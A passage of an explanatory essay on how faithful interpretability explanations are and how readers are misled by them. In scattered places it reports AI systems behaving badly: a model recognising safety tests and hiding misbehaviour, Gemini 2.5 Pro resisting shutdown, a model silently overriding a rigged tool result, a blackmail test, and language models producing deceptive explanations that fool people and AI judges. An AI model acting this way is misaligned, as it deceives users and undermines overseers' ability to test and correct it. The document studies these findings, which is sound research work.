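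The researchers use these rates only to compare situations, because nobody can check them against what the model represents. The method can also miss things. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied and then used its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

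Describing every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write and covers the activations at just one token.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to estimate which words a model's activations represent. It lists individual words instead of writing sentences, so its output can't contain invented quotations, but some of the words are spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that filters out spurious words and gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor results. In Anthropic's tests, this version was also more reliable at finding the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning, which suggests that the cleaner lists don't just look more convincing.

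### Do the labels name real things?

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to how researchers name what they find inside networks. They accuse the field of reification, or treating an abstraction as a tangible thing.

Weatherby and colleagues compare interpretability to early research on intelligence. In the early twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which reduces the correlations among many test scores to a few underlying factors. They treated the main factor as a real thing, general intelligence. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould later objected that the method can produce a factor from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues illustrate this with data about oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. Finding a factor therefore doesn't show that it corresponds to anything real.

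A similar objection applies to sparse autoencoders, because they also find easily labeled features in networks with random weights. Weatherby and colleagues add that researchers at different laboratories don't agree on what a network's internal representations are or how to find them.

The best reply is that researchers can experiment on networks. Spearman couldn't raise a pupil's general intelligence by a chosen amount and see whether every test score rose as predicted, but researchers did the equivalent with the direction labeled "mine" in the Othello network. Such an experiment tests a claim about cause and effect, and could have shown the label to be wrong. Cammarata's work suggests another reply, that a network's neurons exist whether or not anyone analyzes them statistically, though a neuron's label could still be wrong.

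The reply about experiments applies only to labels that researchers have tested. A label based on the examples that most activate a neuron has little more support than Spearman's factor did, and parasite features show that even a successful intervention can mislead. Labels can also go beyond what an experiment could show. Weatherby and colleagues quote Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Olah added that he didn't know what this meant.

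Suppose an experiment showed that strengthening a pattern labeled "fear" made a model refuse more requests. This would be evidence about what the pattern does, but not that the model feels anything. Olah's word "functionally" allows for this difference, but someone who sees only "fear" on a diagram will miss that qualification. The experiment would fully support a plainer label, such as "makes refusals more likely."

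## Do readers notice when an explanation is wrong?

Readers can discount a label such as "fear" if they notice that it goes beyond the evidence. But most readers have nothing to compare an explanation with, so they tend to judge it by whether it makes sense to them. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate their understanding, especially of how things work.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

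In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people know the limits of their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
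3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their experiments found an effect of about half a standard deviation. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

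One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio.

People also overestimate their understanding of a topic more when they think others in their community understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make this worse, because people may feel they know anything they could easily ask it about, or may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

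Haste is less clearly to blame. Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of historical events, some of them under time pressure while memorizing patterns of dots and syllables. Among the 255 students they analyzed, the extra load had no direct effect on how much students overestimated their understanding, though those who did worse on the memory tasks tended to overestimate it more.

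Asking reviewers to write out a network's steps before they approve it might reveal gaps in what they know, but it would not reveal errors in the explanation they read, since people can repeat a false explanation as easily as a true one.

### Why a clear explanation can end the search

Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen argues that they often keep looking while they are confused and stop once the matter feels clear. If so, an explanation that feels clear can stop readers from looking for its faults.

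Part of the evidence comes from experiments on how easily people take in information, which found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. This habit works well when most of the statements people meet are true. Nguyen's claim about clarity goes beyond these experiments, and he calls it a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

Nguyen points out that manipulators have an advantage over honest writers, because an honest explanation has to fit the facts, while a manipulative one only has to feel clear long enough for people to stop checking. People can also stop checking when nobody is manipulating them. Nguyen's examples include official scores such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one number. Organizations often adopt such scores for good reasons, but the scores can still make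 people feel they understand more than they do.

People can learn to distrust the feeling of clarity if they discover that it has misled them. Nguyen contrasts bridge-building, where a bad theory leads to collapsed bridges, with morality, where mistakes have no such obvious result. Explanations of networks can be deceptive because their users do get feedback, but often about the wrong thing. Someone who checked Summary 2 against ordinary outputs would find it right every time and grow more confident in the wrong cause.

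### Hiding what readers would object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations could increase people's trust in a model. Their model relied on race and gender when recommending whether to release defendants on bail. They created explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with more acceptable factors. Law students shown these explanations were up to 9.8 times as likely to trust the model.

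The law students' knowledge of bail could not help them notice that the explanations left out race, because the explanations contained sensible reasons and predicted the model's decisions well. To discover the role of race, the students would have needed to change a defendant's race and run the model again.

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used explanations with hardly any content. They showed 50 people maps with several routes and the travel time for each. Participants chose a route, saw a recommendation from a software agent and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, as if a shop owner had paid to bring drivers past the shop. Four of the agents exploited findings about which explanations people like or ignore, and a fifth did not.

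| Agent | What it presented | How often participants changed their route | Participants who would install it in their car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, true but general remarks about matters such as traffic signals | over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with worse routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the participant's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |
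| Plain | A table of routes ranked by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% | – |

Masters and colleagues emphasize that 88% of participants changed their minds at least once, but this figure is less informative than it sounds because each person had several chances to do so. The gap between 43% and 10.7% is better evidence that the style of an explanation matters, although the plain agent differed both in giving no explanation and in having a ranking that made the faster routes easy to spot.

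Participants could have caught the bad advice by comparing two travel times, but many apparently missed it or didn't mind. They didn't have to drive the slower route, so the experiment probably overstates how easily such an agent would persuade a real driver. However, travelers making real journeys on the London Underground also chose slower routes because of a map.

Language models can produce persuasive explanations for almost any answer. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs* reports a randomized trial in which deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that explanations could make wrong answers look right by reframing the question or expressing more confidence. These explanations also fooled language model judges, so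 having a second model read the explanations isn't enough to solve the problem.

### Sixteen percent or thirty-seven

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first study, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle once on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

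| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, but it made them slightly more confident, as one would expect from Nguyen's argument.

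In the second study, Cohen and colleagues looked at whether people notice an AI's mistakes. They gave 100 people, in five groups of 20, ten hard puzzles each. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The others saw AI answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. The researchers counted a recovery when someone rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. People who saw a written explanation recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

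In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues made this part of a "persuasion paradox" and concluded that written explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving their performance, and can sometimes make it worse. In the August 2026 revision, they report that recovery did not differ significantly between the four kinds of AI support (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, slightly above the usual cutoff of 5%. They softened the title and now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task.

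A result this close to the cutoff doesn't show that the two kinds of support work equally well, particularly with such small groups. The design is a bigger problem because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a different network, DCNet, and the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately. DCNet's mistakes may just have been easier to spot.

Recovery is also only half of the picture, because people can do badly by rejecting correct answers too. Six of the ten AI answers were correct, so:

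accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with correct answers + 0.4 × recovery from wrong ones

People who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the correct answers, compared with 75.8% for people who saw probabilities, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 57.0% compared with 60.5%.

### When explanations help

A third study by Cohen and colleagues gave a very different result. It used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Again, six of the ten answers were correct, and each group had 20 people.

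| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants given ChatGPT-5's explanations were more accurate than any other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They also gave the explanations the highest ratings for clarity, so in this case perceived clarity accompanied better decisions. It is less certain that the explanations helped people recover from the AI's errors by correcting them, because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Even if the improvement is real, people still left more than half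 of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The earlier version suggests that written explanations suit questions posed in words. Readers have to turn an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, but they can check each claim about an LSAT question against the passage. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four answer choices, which may have helped readers see the case for a different one. Being able to check the text can't be the whole reason, though, because readers could also check the experts' explanations, which helped less.

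The probabilities helped the LSAT group only a little. According to the earlier version, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether the answer was right or wrong. A stated probability can help readers catch errors only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

Explanations can also help people who know the subject but not the technology. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between two classifiers of religious messages. One had a higher test score but relied on words such as "Posting". After seeing LIME's explanations of well-chosen examples, 89% of participants picked the other classifier, which worked better on new data. They could tell that such words were irrelevant without training in machine learning.

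Readers have less to check an explanation against when a task has no clear right answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions when given without explanations. Adding a written explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve the results. It also made them less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

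None of these successes shows that people can recognize an unfaithful explanation. The LSAT participants had to judge whether an answer was right, not whether ChatGPT-5 had reached it the way it described. A model can give a sound argument that played no part in its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it explained its addition. In the LIME experiment, the explanations were right about the irrelevant words, so participants didn't have to catch a mistake in them.

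### Researchers as readers

Experts have an advantage in spotting errors about their own subject. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor reading the same diagnosis might notice faulty reasoning or invented details. But a doctor can't tell from medical training whether the model used the symptoms listed in the explanation. Checking that requires examining the model, and people who can do this also misread explanations.

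In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn whether standard tools, including SHAP, helped them find common problems in data and models. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, a problem that can arise even when an explanation is faithful to the model.

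A clear explanation can help people notice that a model is flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

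Snow is easy to recognize, and the explanation highlighted it correctly. The maps were less reliable in the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, and participants who weren't warned about the planted cue failed to find it.

Training may strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be subject to the illusion in their work too. Interpretability researchers could therefore be especially likely to overestimate how well they understand networks, although these studies did not test them.

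Unlike a loan applicant or a defendant, researchers can test an explanation that already seems convincing. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this by checking BERT neurons against other collections of text, and found a problem that rereading the original sentences more carefully would not have revealed.

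## How much loss is too much, and how should it be reported?

Readers rarely notice what an explanation leaves out, so the people who produce it have to measure and report the loss. One percentage isn't enough. Summary 1 of the toy network, "it outputs D", is right 99% of the time for a clerk who handles ordinary inputs, but only 50% of the time for an auditor who gives equal attention to inputs with C on and C off.

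### Three choices behind an error figure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general way to measure loss. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, which should give the same answers as the network to questions about it. Before measuring anything, researchers have to choose three things:

- The questions, and how often each one comes up. A question can be about ordinary behavior ("What is the output for this input?") or about an intervention ("What would the output be if someone switched this neuron off?").
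- The permitted forms of explanation, such as linear probes, circuits or sentences that name a single input.
- A measure of error for each answer, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong.

The loss is then the average error:

loss = sum over all questions of: (share of questions) × (error on that question)

Suppose every question asks for the toy network's output. Summary 1 is wrong exactly when C is on, so its loss is w, the share of questions about inputs with C on. Summary 2, "it outputs A, reversed when C is on", is wrong exactly when A and D differ, so its loss is v, the share of questions about inputs where they differ.

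| Reader | Questions with C on (w) | Questions where A and D differ (v) | Loss of Summary 1 | Loss of Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with ordinary inputs | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Auditor who divides attention equally | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Applicant who asks what changing only A would do | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

Summary 1 is better whenever w is smaller than v, so we can't rank the two summaries without knowing who will use them.

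Several familiar scores are versions of this measure. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the loss when the questions are about swapped activations and every swap counts equally. Researchers who use such a score have chosen a set of questions, even if they never say so.

### Four ways to fail

The framework separates four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

Estimation error is the difference between the measured loss and the true loss caused by limited testing or chance. A tester who tries 100 ordinary inputs has a 37% chance of never seeing one with C on, and would then report that Summary 1 is always right. With 300 inputs, the chance falls to about 5%. Repeating the analysis with different data and settings also helps.

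An explanation can also fit poorly because no explanation of the permitted form fits well. Suppose D is on in half of the auditor's questions, whether or not C is on. Then "it outputs D", "it outputs C" and "it is always on" are each wrong half the time, and so is every other summary that uses at most one input. More testing would only confirm this, so the auditor needs a longer explanation.

If the auditor allows two inputs, several explanations fit equally well. For example, "It outputs D, reversed when C is on" and Summary 2 both have zero loss on ordinary data, so more of that data can't separate them. Testing one case where A and D differ would distinguish them.

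Finally, researchers may measure something other than what they claim, for example by treating a probe's perfect accuracy on A as evidence that the toy network uses A.

The paper considers ties between explanations the deepest of these problems, and shows that a preference for simplicity may not break them. Its example is a network with two redundant neurons, like the earlier one in which either neuron could turn the output on. If circuits are judged only by whether they match the network's output, each neuron alone fits perfectly, and so do the two together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves the two single-neuron circuits, which are symmetric, so no rule about simplicity can favor one.

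Intervening on the neurons does break this tie. If someone switches on one neuron while the input is off, the network's output turns on. A circuit that contains only the other neuron wrongly predicts that the output stays off, so only the circuit with both neurons is correct whichever neuron is switched on.

As long as some permitted explanation is perfect, adding questions can eliminate tied explanations but never introduce new ones. Researchers therefore can't break a tie by asking fewer questions. If a tie remains, the paper recommends reporting every tied explanation instead of picking one.

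### Average error and worst-case error

An average doesn't show who the errors affect. If a clerk uses Summary 1 for a million ordinary decisions, about 10,000 of its predictions will be wrong, all of them for inputs with C on. If C marks a group of people, the summary is wrong about everyone in that group.

The worst-case error is the largest error on any question, however rarely the question comes up. It matters most to someone looking for a rare but dangerous condition. But if every answer is either right or wrong, the worst-case error is 1 for any explanation that ever fails, so it can't distinguish a nearly perfect explanation from a useless one.

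Reporting the error separately for different groups of inputs is a useful compromise, though it works only for groups that someone thought to check. The American map accuracy standards don't break errors down by group, and they allow a tenth of the tested points to be wrong by any distance.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined the two approaches. They averaged over all inputs, but assumed the worst case for every part of the network that their explanation didn't cover.

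They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences. Each network uses a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are much smaller, 41 therefore gets about 77% of the attention.

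Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove that each network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They tried 102 strategies, which range between two extremes:

- The longest proof ignores the explanation and runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences.
- A much shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For 10, 20, 41, 30, it checks simpler sequences made from 41, 30 and at most one of the other two numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original.
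- The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group small numbers together and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
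| Full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Full explanation, cheaper approximation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The paper rounds its counts of operations and unexplained numbers to the nearest power of two, so both are approximate. An unexplained number is one somebody would still have to look up in the network to describe the network's behavior fully.

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof rules out fewer possible errors. Checking simplified sequences, which relies on a modest understanding of the network, gave a large saving in work for the smallest loss. It cut the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by a further 25 points.

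The strength of the guarantee depends on how faithful the explanation is as well as on the length of the proof. Some short proofs assume that attention follows one simple pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation isn't faithful enough.

It can also be a sign of excessive caution. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, each error was small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the total it allowed for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee was worthless. There may be no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. The problem arose even in networks with only one layer and no MLP neurons, so it would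 be a serious obstacle in a large model. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Testing what an explanation calls irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers a test that doesn't require a proof. An explanation that names the important parts of a computation implies that everything else could change without affecting the result. Causal scrubbing makes those changes, all at once:

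1. If the explanation treats an activation as irrelevant, replace it with its value from a randomly chosen input.
2. If the explanation says that only one property of an activation matters, replace it with its value from a random input that shares the property.
3. Repeat this at every step from the output back to the input.
4. Measure how much of the network's performance remains.

Sullivan's elimination rule, which removes supposedly irrelevant parts, has a similar aim. Redwood Research prefers to replace activations rather than remove them, because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Performance might then fall because of the unusual state, even if the activation carried no relevant information.

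Summary 1 implies that C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing C in each input with its value from another input. The output changes only when the two values differ, which happens about 2% of the time with ordinary inputs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) and 50% of the time with the auditor's mix. The result therefore depends on the choice of inputs, just as the loss does.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers had identified three important attention heads. According to their explanation, two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They then added claims about how the heads perform these checks. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance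 when the correct answers are shuffled.

| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, plus how the first two work | 88% |
| Three heads, plus how the third works | 84% |
| Three heads, plus how all of them work | 72% |

The most detailed explanation scored lowest because it made more claims that could be wrong. In another network, the researchers studied induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated phrase will continue as it did the first time. A simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing for more routes by which information could travel raised this to 86%.

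It is unclear whether 72% is a good score. One of the method's inventors later admitted in the comments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The inventor thought a score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but couldn't tell whether an explanation with a lower score was missing a few details or was useless. The team stopped doing interpretability research a few months after the results came out.

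A wrong explanation can also get a high score. Suppose someone mislabels the toy network's D neuron "the A neuron". Causal scrubbing then swaps the neuron's activation only between inputs with the same A. In ordinary data, those inputs also have the same D, so the swaps change nothing and the false label gets a perfect score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't separate two properties that always occur together. The method can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a part of the network that works against the correct answer.

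Causal scrubbing also does not penalize an explanation for including too much. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore tests separately whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. It examines six circuits from earlier research. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

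### What to disclose

None of these methods gives a general limit for acceptable loss. The people who publish an explanation can, however, give readers enough information to apply their own limit. The recommendations in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lead to a short statement that could accompany any explanation. For Summary 1, it would be:

- Inputs covered: ordinary data, in which A and D always match and C is on in 1% of inputs.
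- Unexplained remainder: 1% of these inputs, including every input with C on.
- Random networks: a summary this simple is right on at least 99% of ordinary inputs for any network of this kind, trained or not.
- Rival explanations tried: "it outputs A" is also right 99% of the time, and both "it outputs D, reversed when C is on" and Summary 2 are right 100% of the time.
- Questions it can't answer: what happens when C is on, and whether the network uses A or D.

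The line about random networks is the most damaging. In ordinary data with C off, A and D are either both on or both off, and nothing else varies. The output must therefore match D, be the reverse of D, or stay the same. One of these short summaries will fit all the inputs with C off, whatever the network's weights are. The 99% figure reflects the data and is almost no evidence of what the network learned.

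For less obvious cases, the paper turns the random-network test into a formula:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks tried)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048. If one does, p is 0.095. This comparison is worth making because earlier experiments with probes showed that information in the input can survive random layers.

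Instead of randomizing the whole network, researchers can randomize one part to see whether it contributes anything, or use a copy from partway through training. These tests measure different things, so researchers should report which one they used. Most take little compute because they don't require training the network again.

Disclosure lets readers see which questions researchers chose, though researchers can still choose ones that favor a preferred explanation. The paper also exempts exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for ideas to test, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

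### Matching claims to evidence

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, approached reporting from a different direction. Instead of measuring loss, they ask which conclusions each kind of evidence allows. They begin with the warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis that could be wrong.
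2. Don't assume that the network uses all the information it contains.
3. Don't assume that a part's role is known because changing it affects the output.
4. Don't assume that knowing each part's role shows how the parts work together.
5. Check what stays the same in other conditions and in other networks trained for the same task.

In the toy network, switching off the Both neuron when D and C are both on changes the output. This shows that the neuron matters, but not what it does. A further test is to switch it on when only D is on. If the neuron counteracts the other two, this should push the output from 1 down to −1, and it does.

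Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an example from neuroscience. Mice that are about to move have preparatory activity on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Both experiments were needed to show that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

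These principles help researchers work out which claim a loss figure supports. A probe and an intervention can both have an error of 5% but support different claims. But Hu and colleagues offer no way to decide how large an error is acceptable, so a researcher could follow all their advice and still not know whether a score of 72% is good enough. The two proposals work better together, with each error figure attached to a specific claim.

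The fifth principle would also add a useful line to the disclosure statement. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network may find different features, even though those features cover much the same directions. Researchers who use only one autoencoder should therefore make their claim about the shared directions, unless they have evidence for the individual features.

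### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks, not by approximation error. They base this partly on their own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They reduced the autoencoders' errors but had no idea what a smaller error would allow them to do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

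Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehavior in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. Researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was unreliable, even though the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

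This is a strong argument against demanding a complete explanation before using one. It also answers the question that the causal scrubbing researchers could not, because a practical task gives an error figure a meaning. An explanation with a loss of 30% is good enough for a task if people who use it succeed, and do better than they would with a simpler method. The DeepMind researchers insist on that comparison. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in one experiment, they just read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

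A method's success at a task doesn't show why it worked. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but not all of them brought out the hidden misbehavior. Someone who measured only the mentions would have counted all of these directions as successes. The DeepMind researchers call the risk of side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work. They also warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception.

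The two approaches overlap. Choosing a practical task is one way to choose the questions an explanation has to answer, and the DeepMind researchers accept that predicting the result of an intervention can be such a task. They also recommend testing on different data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical view, but points out that a test of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if nobody compares the result with a random network or reports the uncertainty.

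The choice matters most when conditions change. On ordinary data, the clerk could rely on Summary 2 for years without an error. Suppose the organization then changes its forms, so that A and D become independent and each is on half of the time. Summary 2 is now right only 50% of the time, while Summary 1, which had looked slightly worse, is still right 99% of the time. A clerk who keeps checking the predictions will discover the problem soon after the change, but only after some decisions have gone wrong. A test on one input where A and D differ would have revealed it before the change.
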